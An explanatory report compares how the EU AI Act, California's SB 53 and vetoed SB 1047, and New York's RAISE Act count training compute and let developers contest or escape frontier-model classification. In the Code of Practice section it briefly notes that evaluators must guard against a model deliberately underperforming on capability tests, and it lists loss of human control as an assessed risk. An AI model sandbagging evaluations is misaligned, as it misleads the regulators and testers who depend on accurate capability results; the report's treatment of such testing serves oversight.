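California and New York define how to count training compute in almost identical words. SB 53, as reproduced on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) page, counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats this. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that later training can carry a model across the threshold even if its original run stayed below it. For example, a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier model in both states.

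| Computation | EU guidelines, towards 10^25 | California and New York, towards 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a distillation teacher | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Not counted | Not mentioned |
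| Integer operations | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Permitted error | 30% | None stated |

The state definitions are shorter and leave more open to dispute. Neither statute settles whether private synthetic data is part of the "original training run", and neither prescribes a method for estimating compute. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the amended act, so it may be able to fill some of these gaps. According to Cooley, California's agency has no comparable power.

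It is also unclear whose computation counts. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. The model now exceeds 10^26 operations in total, so it appears to be a frontier model. But both states define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold, and the second company has used only a fifth of it. On the most natural reading, the second company has no duties. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

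The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, regardless of how many operations its training used. The March 2026 amendments removed this rule and the $100 million cost test.

### Pistillo and Villalobos on legal gaps

Even a perfect count of training compute can understate a model's capabilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that add capability without a matching increase in the compute that the law counts. It compares President Biden's executive order, then still in force, with the AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047.

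The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already over the threshold and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos considered counting all fine-tuning, as the AI Act appears to, but thought this impractical. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They proposed adding fine-tuning compute to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

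The 15% comes from an estimate of how much extra training produces a detectable improvement. In data from an earlier scaling study, loss varied by about 1% from chance, so they looked for a fall of 2%. Loss in that study fell with compute raised to the power of 0.15, which gives a required increase of:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The calculation gives 14.4%, which the researchers rounded up. It concerns average error on general text, but developers usually fine-tune a model for something more specific. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. California and New York have since chosen to count all of a developer's own fine-tuning. This probably doesn't create the burden the two researchers feared, because making a small change to a Llama model does not make someone a frontier developer.

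Their second case was model reuse, which covers distillation and related methods in which a new model learns from an old one. They offered two remedies. A legislator could regulate every new model that learned from one above the threshold, whether or not the developer had released the older model. New York's original distillation rule was close to this. Alternatively, a legislator could set a threshold ten times lower for models made through reuse, at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

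The evidence for a tenfold reduction is weak. Some of it comes from studies of reinforcement-learning agents that learned from earlier agents, and some comes from comparisons of model size instead of training compute. In the language-model data that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. This 2.5-fold reduction would justify a European threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

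Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and then training the larger version. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the AI Act probably adds the compute from the two stages together, and the Commission's later rule on starting parameters confirms it. But adding the stages does not account for the method's efficiency. Studies found that expanded models needed 20% to 76% less compute than models trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested an EU threshold of 5 × 10^24 operations for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. Because the range of savings is so wide, a developer and a regulator could agree on the number of operations and still disagree about how to adjust for efficiency.

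Inference, the computation a model uses to answer a request, was the hardest case. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request can be equivalent to using about 100 times as much training compute. The gains continue further for mathematics and coding. They proposed converting the extra inference into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal inference would then count as 10^26, well above the European threshold.

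They acknowledged that so much computation per request might be too expensive to be common, and that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models that could qualify. Counting inference also raises a legal problem, because the same model could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another. Training compute is a property of the model, but the amount of inference can change with every request, and once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone who runs it can choose that amount.

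## How the EU presumption is raised and contested

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 sets out the procedure for notifying the European Commission and contesting the classification, which applies once a model passes the threshold or its developer learns that it will. The amendments of July 2026 left both articles unchanged. Most of the practical detail comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

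If a developer plans a 100-billion-parameter model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds reinforcement learning that brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission. It may argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class.

### Notification

The provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The provider usually knows before the model meets the threshold, because the Commission expects it to estimate training compute before pre-training. An estimate above 10^25 starts the two weeks. The developer in the example estimated 9 × 10^24 at that point, so it did not have to notify the Commission. Its two weeks start when it can foresee that reinforcement learning will probably push the model over the threshold, which may be months before that training takes place.

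The notification can be short. It must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider made it, including any approximations. Test results matter only if the provider wants to contest the classification.

According to Recital 112, which appears on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* page, early notice lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, prepare for them and start talking to their providers. This is especially important if the developer plans an open-source release, because measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out once anyone can download the model.

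If a provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition.

### What the provider has to disprove

Crossing the threshold raises a presumption about a model's capabilities, but the provider's rebuttal under Article 52(2) must show that the model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement". Read literally, this requires the provider to concede that its model is among the most capable and argue that it still presents no such risks. A developer with a large but mediocre model would want to argue instead that the model is not among the most capable, but Article 52 does not mention that argument.

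Recital 112 avoids the problem by presuming systemic risk itself, but a recital can only help a court interpret an article, not replace its wording. An early paragraph of the guidelines describes Article 51(2) as a presumption of systemic risk, and a later one correctly quotes it as a presumption of high-impact capabilities.

The Commission resolves the mismatch through the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A model without those capabilities therefore cannot present systemic risk under the Act, even if it is dangerous. On this reading, a provider can succeed in its challenge by showing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. Probably no other reading would make the procedure useful to the developers most likely to need it, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can confirm this one.

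The provider then has a choice of arguments.

| | "The model is not that capable" | "The model is capable but harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must show | Its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models | It matches the most advanced models but presents no systemic risk |
| Evidence | Benchmark results, forecasts, facts about the model's design and training | The model's "specific characteristics"; the guidelines give no example |
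| Main difficulty | The comparison changes as other models improve | Safeguards do not count |

The second argument is hard to make. Besides high-impact capabilities, the definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market, due either to the model's reach or to actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or security. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. A company that offers a leading model only to a dozen hospitals could argue that the model's reach is too small for systemic risk. But a thief could copy the model, or the company could open it to everyone next month. The Commission might also regard restricted access as a safeguard, which would rule the argument out.

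### What "exceptionally" adds

Article 52(2) treats a model that exceeds the threshold but poses no systemic risk as an exception. The European Commission places the burden of producing evidence on the provider, then considers whether the provider has offered "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption".

That standard is a little odd because a provider can call the presumption into question without disproving it, but "manifestly" means that the doubt must be plain from what the provider submits. The Commission must also reject arguments that fail to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, so a provider that raises a real but debatable doubt will probably lose.

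Nearly the same wording appears in the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that gives large online platforms special duties as "gatekeepers". Companies above its size thresholds may also argue that they are exceptions. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It rejected ByteDance's arguments about TikTok, and the EU's General Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge in July 2024. Rebuttals can therefore succeed under that law despite the word "exceptionally". AI developers may have a harder time because a model still in training lacks the market history that an established platform can use as evidence.

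Successful challenges to the presumption would become less exceptional as the leading models move further past the threshold. In 2024, only a handful of models would have met the threshold, and almost any model above 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier. Training compute has grown so quickly that a model just above 10^25 FLOP can now be far behind the leading models. If many developers have such models, their cases are no longer exceptional in the ordinary sense. The Commission would then have to give little weight to the requirement that a case be exceptional or keep many unremarkable models in the systemic-risk class.

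Under the guidelines, the Commission considers how far a model's training compute exceeds the threshold when it decides whether the model is among the most advanced. A developer whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore starts with a better case against the presumption than one whose model was trained with 10^26.

### Evidence about capabilities

A provider that disputes its model's capabilities should submit what it knows at the time about the capabilities the model has or will have. The Commission accepts both actual benchmark results and forecasts, including forecasts from scaling laws. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that could affect capability:

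- the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples;
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and how it trained the model;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- the tools it should be able to use and the length of text it should be able to read at once.

A forecast might work as follows. Suppose the leading models used 30 times as much compute as the developer's 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and score 85% on a broad test of knowledge. With Mertens and colleagues' figure of 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute, the difference in the logarithm of the odds is:

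0.79 × log₁₀(30) ≈ 1.17

The odds at 85% are about 5.7 to 1. Dividing them by e^1.17, or about 3.2, gives 1.8 to 1, or a score of about 64%. The provider could attach that forecast to its notification as evidence that its model will be well behind.

The forecast assumes that the developer uses its compute about as efficiently as the leading developers do. Efficiency varies so much between models that the Commission would have good reason to doubt an industry-wide average. Results from the developer's own smaller models, trained with the same methods, would be more convincing.

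No official benchmark or score separates high-impact capabilities from lesser ones. Between September 2024 and June 2025, a pool of experts worked on methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection* (2025). Their work informed the guidelines, but *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the Commission gave no exhaustive list or methodology for determining systemic risk. A provider does not know which models its model will be compared with, or how close a score has to be to "match" theirs. It is also unclear what happens to a model that is mediocre overall but equals the best at one dangerous skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

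The comparison also changes over time, because the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models. The European Commission expects the required level of ability to change as models improve. If last year's best model could help criminals break into a hospital's network, a new model of equal ability can do the same, yet its provider may be able to show that it is not among the most advanced. The Commission could still designate such a model, so an accepted rebuttal is not final.

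Timing can also work against the provider, because the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Suppose a provider notifies in January, when the best models score 70% on some benchmark, and forecasts 72% for a model that it will finish in October. If the best models score 85% by October, the new model will be well behind them when it is finished, even though the January comparison put it at the front.

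Article 52(2) allows the provider to present arguments "with its notification", which would seem to rule out a second attempt later. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider new information that arrives after the notification. It may also take account of uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a later reassessment. For a developer that notifies before training, this flexibility is more useful than the original right to submit arguments.

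### Why safeguards do not count

A provider cannot remove its model from the systemic-risk class by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests. In its guidelines, the Commission treats such safeguards as managing systemic risk without removing it. It adds in its FAQ that a model with good safeguards may present "acceptable" systemic risk and still belong in the class. The provider has to show that the model would present no systemic risk even without safeguards.

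Without this rule, a provider could use safeguards to take its model out of the class, which would end its legal duty to maintain them. It could then weaken them, at least until the Commission intervened. Users can also sometimes get around the model's refusals, and anyone who steals the model may be able to train them away.

The guidelines do not settle how to treat a provider that removes dangerous material before training. Suppose a provider leaves out most of virology and its model never becomes good at the subject. That choice affects what the model can do, and the Commission asks about data selection when it assesses capabilities, but the provider may have made the choice purely for safety. If the model still matches the leading models at everything else, the provider would have to argue that the model is capable but harmless, and the Commission could answer that leaving out the data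 was a safeguard. The better approach would be to ask whether someone with the finished model could easily restore the missing ability.

### The decision and the wait for it

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and hear its response. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

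Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for that decision, so an AI provider has no date to plan around. Under the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, the Commission normally has 45 working days to designate a gatekeeper once it has the complete information.

| Event | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|
| The provider submits arguments | The systemic-risk duties continue |
| The Commission rejects them | The classification stands, with duties from the moment the model met the condition |
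| The Commission accepts them | The duties end when the provider learns of the decision |
| The facts behind an acceptance change substantially | The provider must notify again, and the Commission may reverse its decision |
| An acceptance turns out to rest on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information | The same |

If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the duties end only from that day. As the guidelines are worded, a provider that ignored the duties before then because it expected the Commission to agree would still have broken the law, even if it was right about its model.

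A provider that has won its case may have to notify the Commission again if it trains the model further, because the Commission regards the result as the same model. The developer in the example would have to do so if it added another round of reinforcement learning that greatly improved the model's coding, even if it sold the improved version under a new name.

When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the Act gives the provider a formal right to request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider that fails to rebut the presumption, so that provider depends on the flexibility the Commission describes in its FAQ.

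### The duties at stake

An accepted rebuttal releases a provider from the four main duties in Article 55, which the European Commission summarises in its FAQ:

1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
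4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion and theft.

A provider that successfully rebuts the presumption still has the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Open-source developers gain more from a rebuttal because the Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties only if they have no systemic risk. A successful rebuttal therefore restores the exemption that a model lost by crossing the threshold.

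Most providers in the systemic-risk class follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A provider that uses another method must explain to the Commission why that method is adequate.

The Code's chapter on safety and security sets out a process for meeting the general duties. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk. Before releasing its model, the signatory identifies and analyses the risks the model could pose and decides whether they are acceptable. The main risks to assess are attacks on computer systems, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

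Model evaluations supply much of the evidence. They may include question sets, practical tasks, attacks by expert testers and experiments that measure how much the model helps people do something harmful. During training, a signatory can use lighter, automated tests at set points, but it needs a full assessment before release. The Code also requires testers to make a serious effort to elicit the model's full ability, using better prompts, tools, more computation per answer or further training. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

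The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the commitment on staff and management. Providers must also assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance that they are managed effectively. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

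Much of this work serves all of a company's models. A developer that already has one undisputed frontier model would save little by removing a second, weaker model from the class, because it would still need the framework, the staff and most of the security. The procedure is most useful to a developer whose only large model is slightly over the threshold.

### Testing as a way out and as a duty

The same tests can help a provider contest its classification and comply with Article 55, but these aims conflict. The provider needs low scores to leave the class, but to comply it has to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities, which is likely to produce higher scores.

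This gives a provider that contests its classification a reason to test its model lightly. Suppose the developer in the example reports that its model solves 30% of a set of hacking exercises. With better tools and ten attempts at each exercise, the same model might solve 60%. The 30% figure may be accurate and still lead the Commission to underestimate the model.

Because the provider must comply with Article 55 while it waits for a decision, it should soon have results from more thorough tests, which the Commission can compare with those in the provider's submission. If the provider leaves out the 60% result and wins, the Commission can reverse the decision because the information was substantially incomplete. This protection against omissions is weak at first, when a provider may have only forecasts, and becomes stronger once there is a model to test.

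A provider that successfully contests the presumption must still report substantial changes to the facts on which the decision rested, but it no longer has to carry out the evaluations that might reveal them. A large new round of training would be hard to overlook, but a gradual improvement from better tools or prompting might go unnoticed because Article 55 would not require the provider to look for it.

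### No public record of a rebuttal

By early December 2026, no provider was publicly known to have notified the Commission of a particular model or contested a classification, and no Commission decision accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments had become public. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, but no official list was known. The Commission's press release of 30 July, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions no such list and no designation.

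The AI Office appears to know which models are in the systemic-risk class. On its enforcement page, the European Commission reports that the Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has discussed with them how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. The Office presumably had its own working list to decide who should get those questions.

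Outsiders have to guess which models count as systemic-risk models. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a study by a research group in Dublin, treats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol as such because of their size, their technical advances and their place among the leading models. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI notified the Commission or what the Commission decided. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission also declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

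Confidentiality partly explains why model names have not been published. Providers often have to notify before training, so a complete list could reveal products that competitors do not know about, and Article 52(6) protects trade secrets. This is a weak reason to withhold the names of models that anyone can already buy. The timetable may also explain a little, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027, and that can include newer versions built on the same pre-training run.

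The Commission must give reasons to the provider, but Article 52 does not require it to publish them. Without published decisions, nobody outside the Commission and the companies involved can tell how strict the "sufficiently substantiated" standard is, so the next provider has to work out for itself what meets it.

### Criticism and replies

Critics have mostly objected to the rules around the rebuttal procedure, perhaps because there are no known cases to argue about. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies complained about the Act's regulatory burden when the guidelines appeared. The Commission presented the guidelines as a way to make the Act easier to apply.

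The complaint is strongest for a model that will eventually leave the class. Its provider has to pay for evaluations, security and risk management while it waits, with no date for a decision and no refund if it wins. Suspending the duties during the wait would fix this, but it would give every provider a reason to submit arguments, however poor. A large cluster can reach the threshold in less than a month, so even a one-month suspension could cover an entire training run. A deadline for the Commission to decide would ease the burden without letting providers put off their duties by submitting poor arguments.

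Academic lawyers as well as practitioners have criticized the standard's vagueness. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes uncertainty about systemic risk permanent by turning it into a flexible legal category. The moving comparison with the most advanced models is a good example. The Commission answers that a fixed level of ability would soon be out of date, which is a reasonable concern given how quickly models improve. But it could keep the level flexible and still publish, every few months, the benchmarks it uses and the scores it currently regards as high-impact, so that providers would know how their models compare before they filed.

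Another worry is that the procedure depends on companies to report themselves. According to Bertuzzi (2026), an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The European Commission wrote in its FAQ that it expected notifications "without any further delay", which suggests that some were late.

The AIAL researchers found similar problems with another duty, the public summary of training data. By 7 August 2026 they had found 39 summaries, only one of them from a Chinese company, and believed that 20 more were missing. They judged that most providers were treating the duty as a formality. A poor summary does not prove that a provider miscounts its compute, but the presumption starts with the provider's own count, which outsiders can check much less easily than whether a summary exists.

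The Commission has relied mainly on cooperation and still describes technical discussions with providers as its first tool of choice. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It has also opened a confidential channel for people working with providers to report violations. This may be the most useful tool for finding a model the Commission was never notified of, because employees know how much compute a training run used.

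## American laws, from exemption by testing to a fixed trigger

In the EU, a provider has to persuade the Commission that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. For a few months in 2024, a California bill included an easier exemption from a similar class. Developers could have tested their own models and certified that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. The Legislature removed the exemption before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed. The three state laws enacted since then have no such exemption.

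### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure in the state laws comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), a developer whose model exceeded it had to report the results of adversarial tests. These tests covered help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Until the federal standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on such tests, a developer had to report only those it had chosen to run, so a developer that ran none had no results to report.

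Both the 10^26 figure and the lower 10^23 figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences were stopgaps, because the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define better technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The reporting rule did not exempt developers whose models were harmless. The burden was modest, though, because a developer with reassuring test results could meet most of the duty by submitting them.

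Another part of the order came closer to a presumption about capability. It told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Until the Secretary defined which models qualified, any model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that speed would need roughly 100,000 H100 chips, and at full speed it would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

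The order gave a customer no way to show that its model lacked the presumed capability. The cluster condition also made the presumption easy to avoid, because a customer could train an identical model with half as many chips in twice the time.

### The exemption in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required every developer of a "covered model" to assess before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

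A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered a model doing that much damage by acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them, and other threats of similar severity. The capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

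By 5 June the bill called this exemption a "limited duty exemption", and developers did not have to seek it. The California Legislature's June text also relaxed the standard, requiring a developer to have "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The bill specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

To claim the exemption before training, a developer had to show that the planned model would be no more capable in general than either a model not covered by the law that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or another exempt model. It then filed a certificate, under penalty of perjury, with a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which did not have to approve it.

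Few developers of leading models could have used this route. Suppose a company's last model took 8 × 10^25 operations, was plainly harmless and scored 50% on a broad test. The company plans a successor with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 1.5 times as much compute. On Mertens and colleagues' figures, this would raise the expected score to about 53%, so the successor would be slightly too capable to pass the comparison. Companies usually spend more on training because they want a more capable model. The route suited large specialised models better. SB 1047 was not limited to general-purpose models, so it could have covered a very large weather model with little general capability.

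A developer without an exemption could still train its model, but first had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to specify which test results would show that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to explain how the tests allowed for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The developer therefore had to set the passing results before training, which would have made it harder to choose tests afterwards that favored the model.

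After training, the developer ran those tests. If the model passed, the developer could declare it exempt, and most of the remaining duties no longer applied, including annual certification and safeguards before release. The developer still had to report some kinds of safety incident within 72 hours. It could release the model before filing its methods and results, which were due within 90 days and no later than 30 days after public or commercial use began.

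Safeguards would not have helped a model pass, because a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model. The bill thus required serious elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability) from any developer that wanted an exemption.

The exemption mattered most to developers who publish their models' parameters, because they cannot control what others do with a model after release. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, published on the bill's campaign website, said these developers could openly release any covered model if they tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked the listed capabilities.

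A developer that made a good-faith mistake before training could correct it by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and suspending the model until it complied. An exemption gave no protection if it was unreasonable, meaning that the developer had reached the wrong conclusion because it ignored a foreseeable risk or weakness in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if NIST, the new state office, a recognised testing organisation or the developer of a comparable model had identified it before the model's release. For example, if a rival had shown in March that better tools doubled a comparable model's score on hacking exercises, a developer that released a model in June without trying such tools could not rely on its low score.

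| | EU rebuttal | SB 1047 exemption, June 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The European Commission | The developer, though the state could later sue |
| What the developer must show | No systemic risk, usually because the model is less capable than the leaders | No hazardous capability, and none nearly within reach |
| When | With the notification, with some room for later evidence | Before training by comparison, or after training by testing |
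| Duties in the meantime | Continue until the Commission accepts the arguments | Continue until the developer makes its own determination |
| Do safeguards count? | No | No |

The California bill had a better test for exemption than the EU does. The test was whether the model could help cause specific harms, which does not depend on what competitors have built. In the EU, a model can become easier to remove from the class merely because other models have overtaken it. But California let developers assess their own models with no review before release, which is a weak arrangement when one answer saves the developer money.

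### Why the Legislature dropped it

The early bill took account of a model's ability in two places, the exemption and the definition of a covered model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the bill originally covered models above 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those on common benchmarks. The definition would therefore have reached models that used less compute as training methods improved.

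The June text removed the benchmark test and added a condition that the compute must cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. If they were right, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to qualify, rather than 10^26, and that number would have doubled roughly every two years as computation became cheaper. However, their estimate assumed cheap chip rental, while the bill used average market prices.

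The exemption was removed next. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives two main reasons. One is that the bill asked developers to assess a model before it existed. The analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "catch-22" because developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had made the determination.

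The Chamber misread the bill. A developer that could not claim the exemption before training could still train the model under safeguards, test it and claim the exemption then. The bill's real defect was the option to claim the exemption before training, which was nearly useless to anyone building a model more capable than earlier ones. The Legislature could have removed that option and kept the exemption based on tests of the finished model.

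The committee also reasoned that, because the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky, it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely. This amounts to treating compute as conclusive proof of risk. Yet in the same analysis, the committee said that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be completely harmless, and that in five years it might be pointless to test them rigorously when models a thousand times larger existed.

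The committee proposed to address that possibility by letting the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. Raising the threshold would help if nearly all models of a given size proved harmless, but it would also exempt any dangerous models of that size. It would not help a developer whose model was unusually weak for its size.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that removing the exemption made the bill more burdensome without improving safety. The bill did become more burdensome, because developers of harmless models would have had to do more. But the claim about safety assumes that developers would rarely have exempted a dangerous model. Testers can easily miss a capability, and a developer hoping for an exemption has less reason to look hard. The exemption also rewarded developers for finding out what their models could do, a benefit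 that neither side emphasized.

The final text that the California Legislature passed in August required every developer of a covered model to assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Test results therefore still determined whether the developer could release the model, but not whether the law covered it.

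Under the final text, developers were also to take safeguards into account, where appropriate, when testing for unreasonable risk. Considering safeguards was safer than it would have been under the exemption, because a model that passed the tests now remained subject to the law.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. He argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive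 data.

These objections call for different remedies. Exempting large models that testing showed could do no serious harm might have answered part of the complaint about strict standards. But a model with hazardous capabilities would still have been covered, even if its customers used it only to summarise emails. The exemption would also have done nothing about dangerous small models, which the law would have to cover in some other way.

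According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think-tank, critics also argued that the bill would become outdated because it could not adopt other measures as the technology changed. They said it might therefore capture routine development while missing efficient smaller models. Under the final text, a state agency could change the number of operations starting in 2027, but it could not replace compute with another measure or alter the $100 million condition.

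Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before adopting AI safety rules, and he commissioned the expert group that wrote the California report. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also does not cover small models. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in how demanding its duties are.

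### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 applies to a frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The limit to foundation models partly replaces the old exemption. A weather model is outside the law because its developer did not design it for general use, so nobody has to prove that it is harmless.

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) records that an earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Legislature raised it to meet opponents' concerns, dropped compulsory audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

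Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model. The report gives the developer's website and a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to cover dangerous capabilities, even if a start-up with little revenue has trained the most capable model in the world, although the start-up would still have to report critical safety incidents.

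A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework explains how the developer sets and applies thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model reaches one, and how it uses assessment results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer also sends the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

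New York's RAISE Act also moved from strict to lighter duties. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 gave it California's threshold and revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the frameworks and transparency reports are now identical in the two states.

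New York's law differs more in who supervises developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law firm Alston & Bird describes that power as including standards for frontier model safety, so the office might be able to specify how thoroughly developers should assess capabilities. It probably could not exempt harmless models by rule, because the act itself defines a frontier model by compute.

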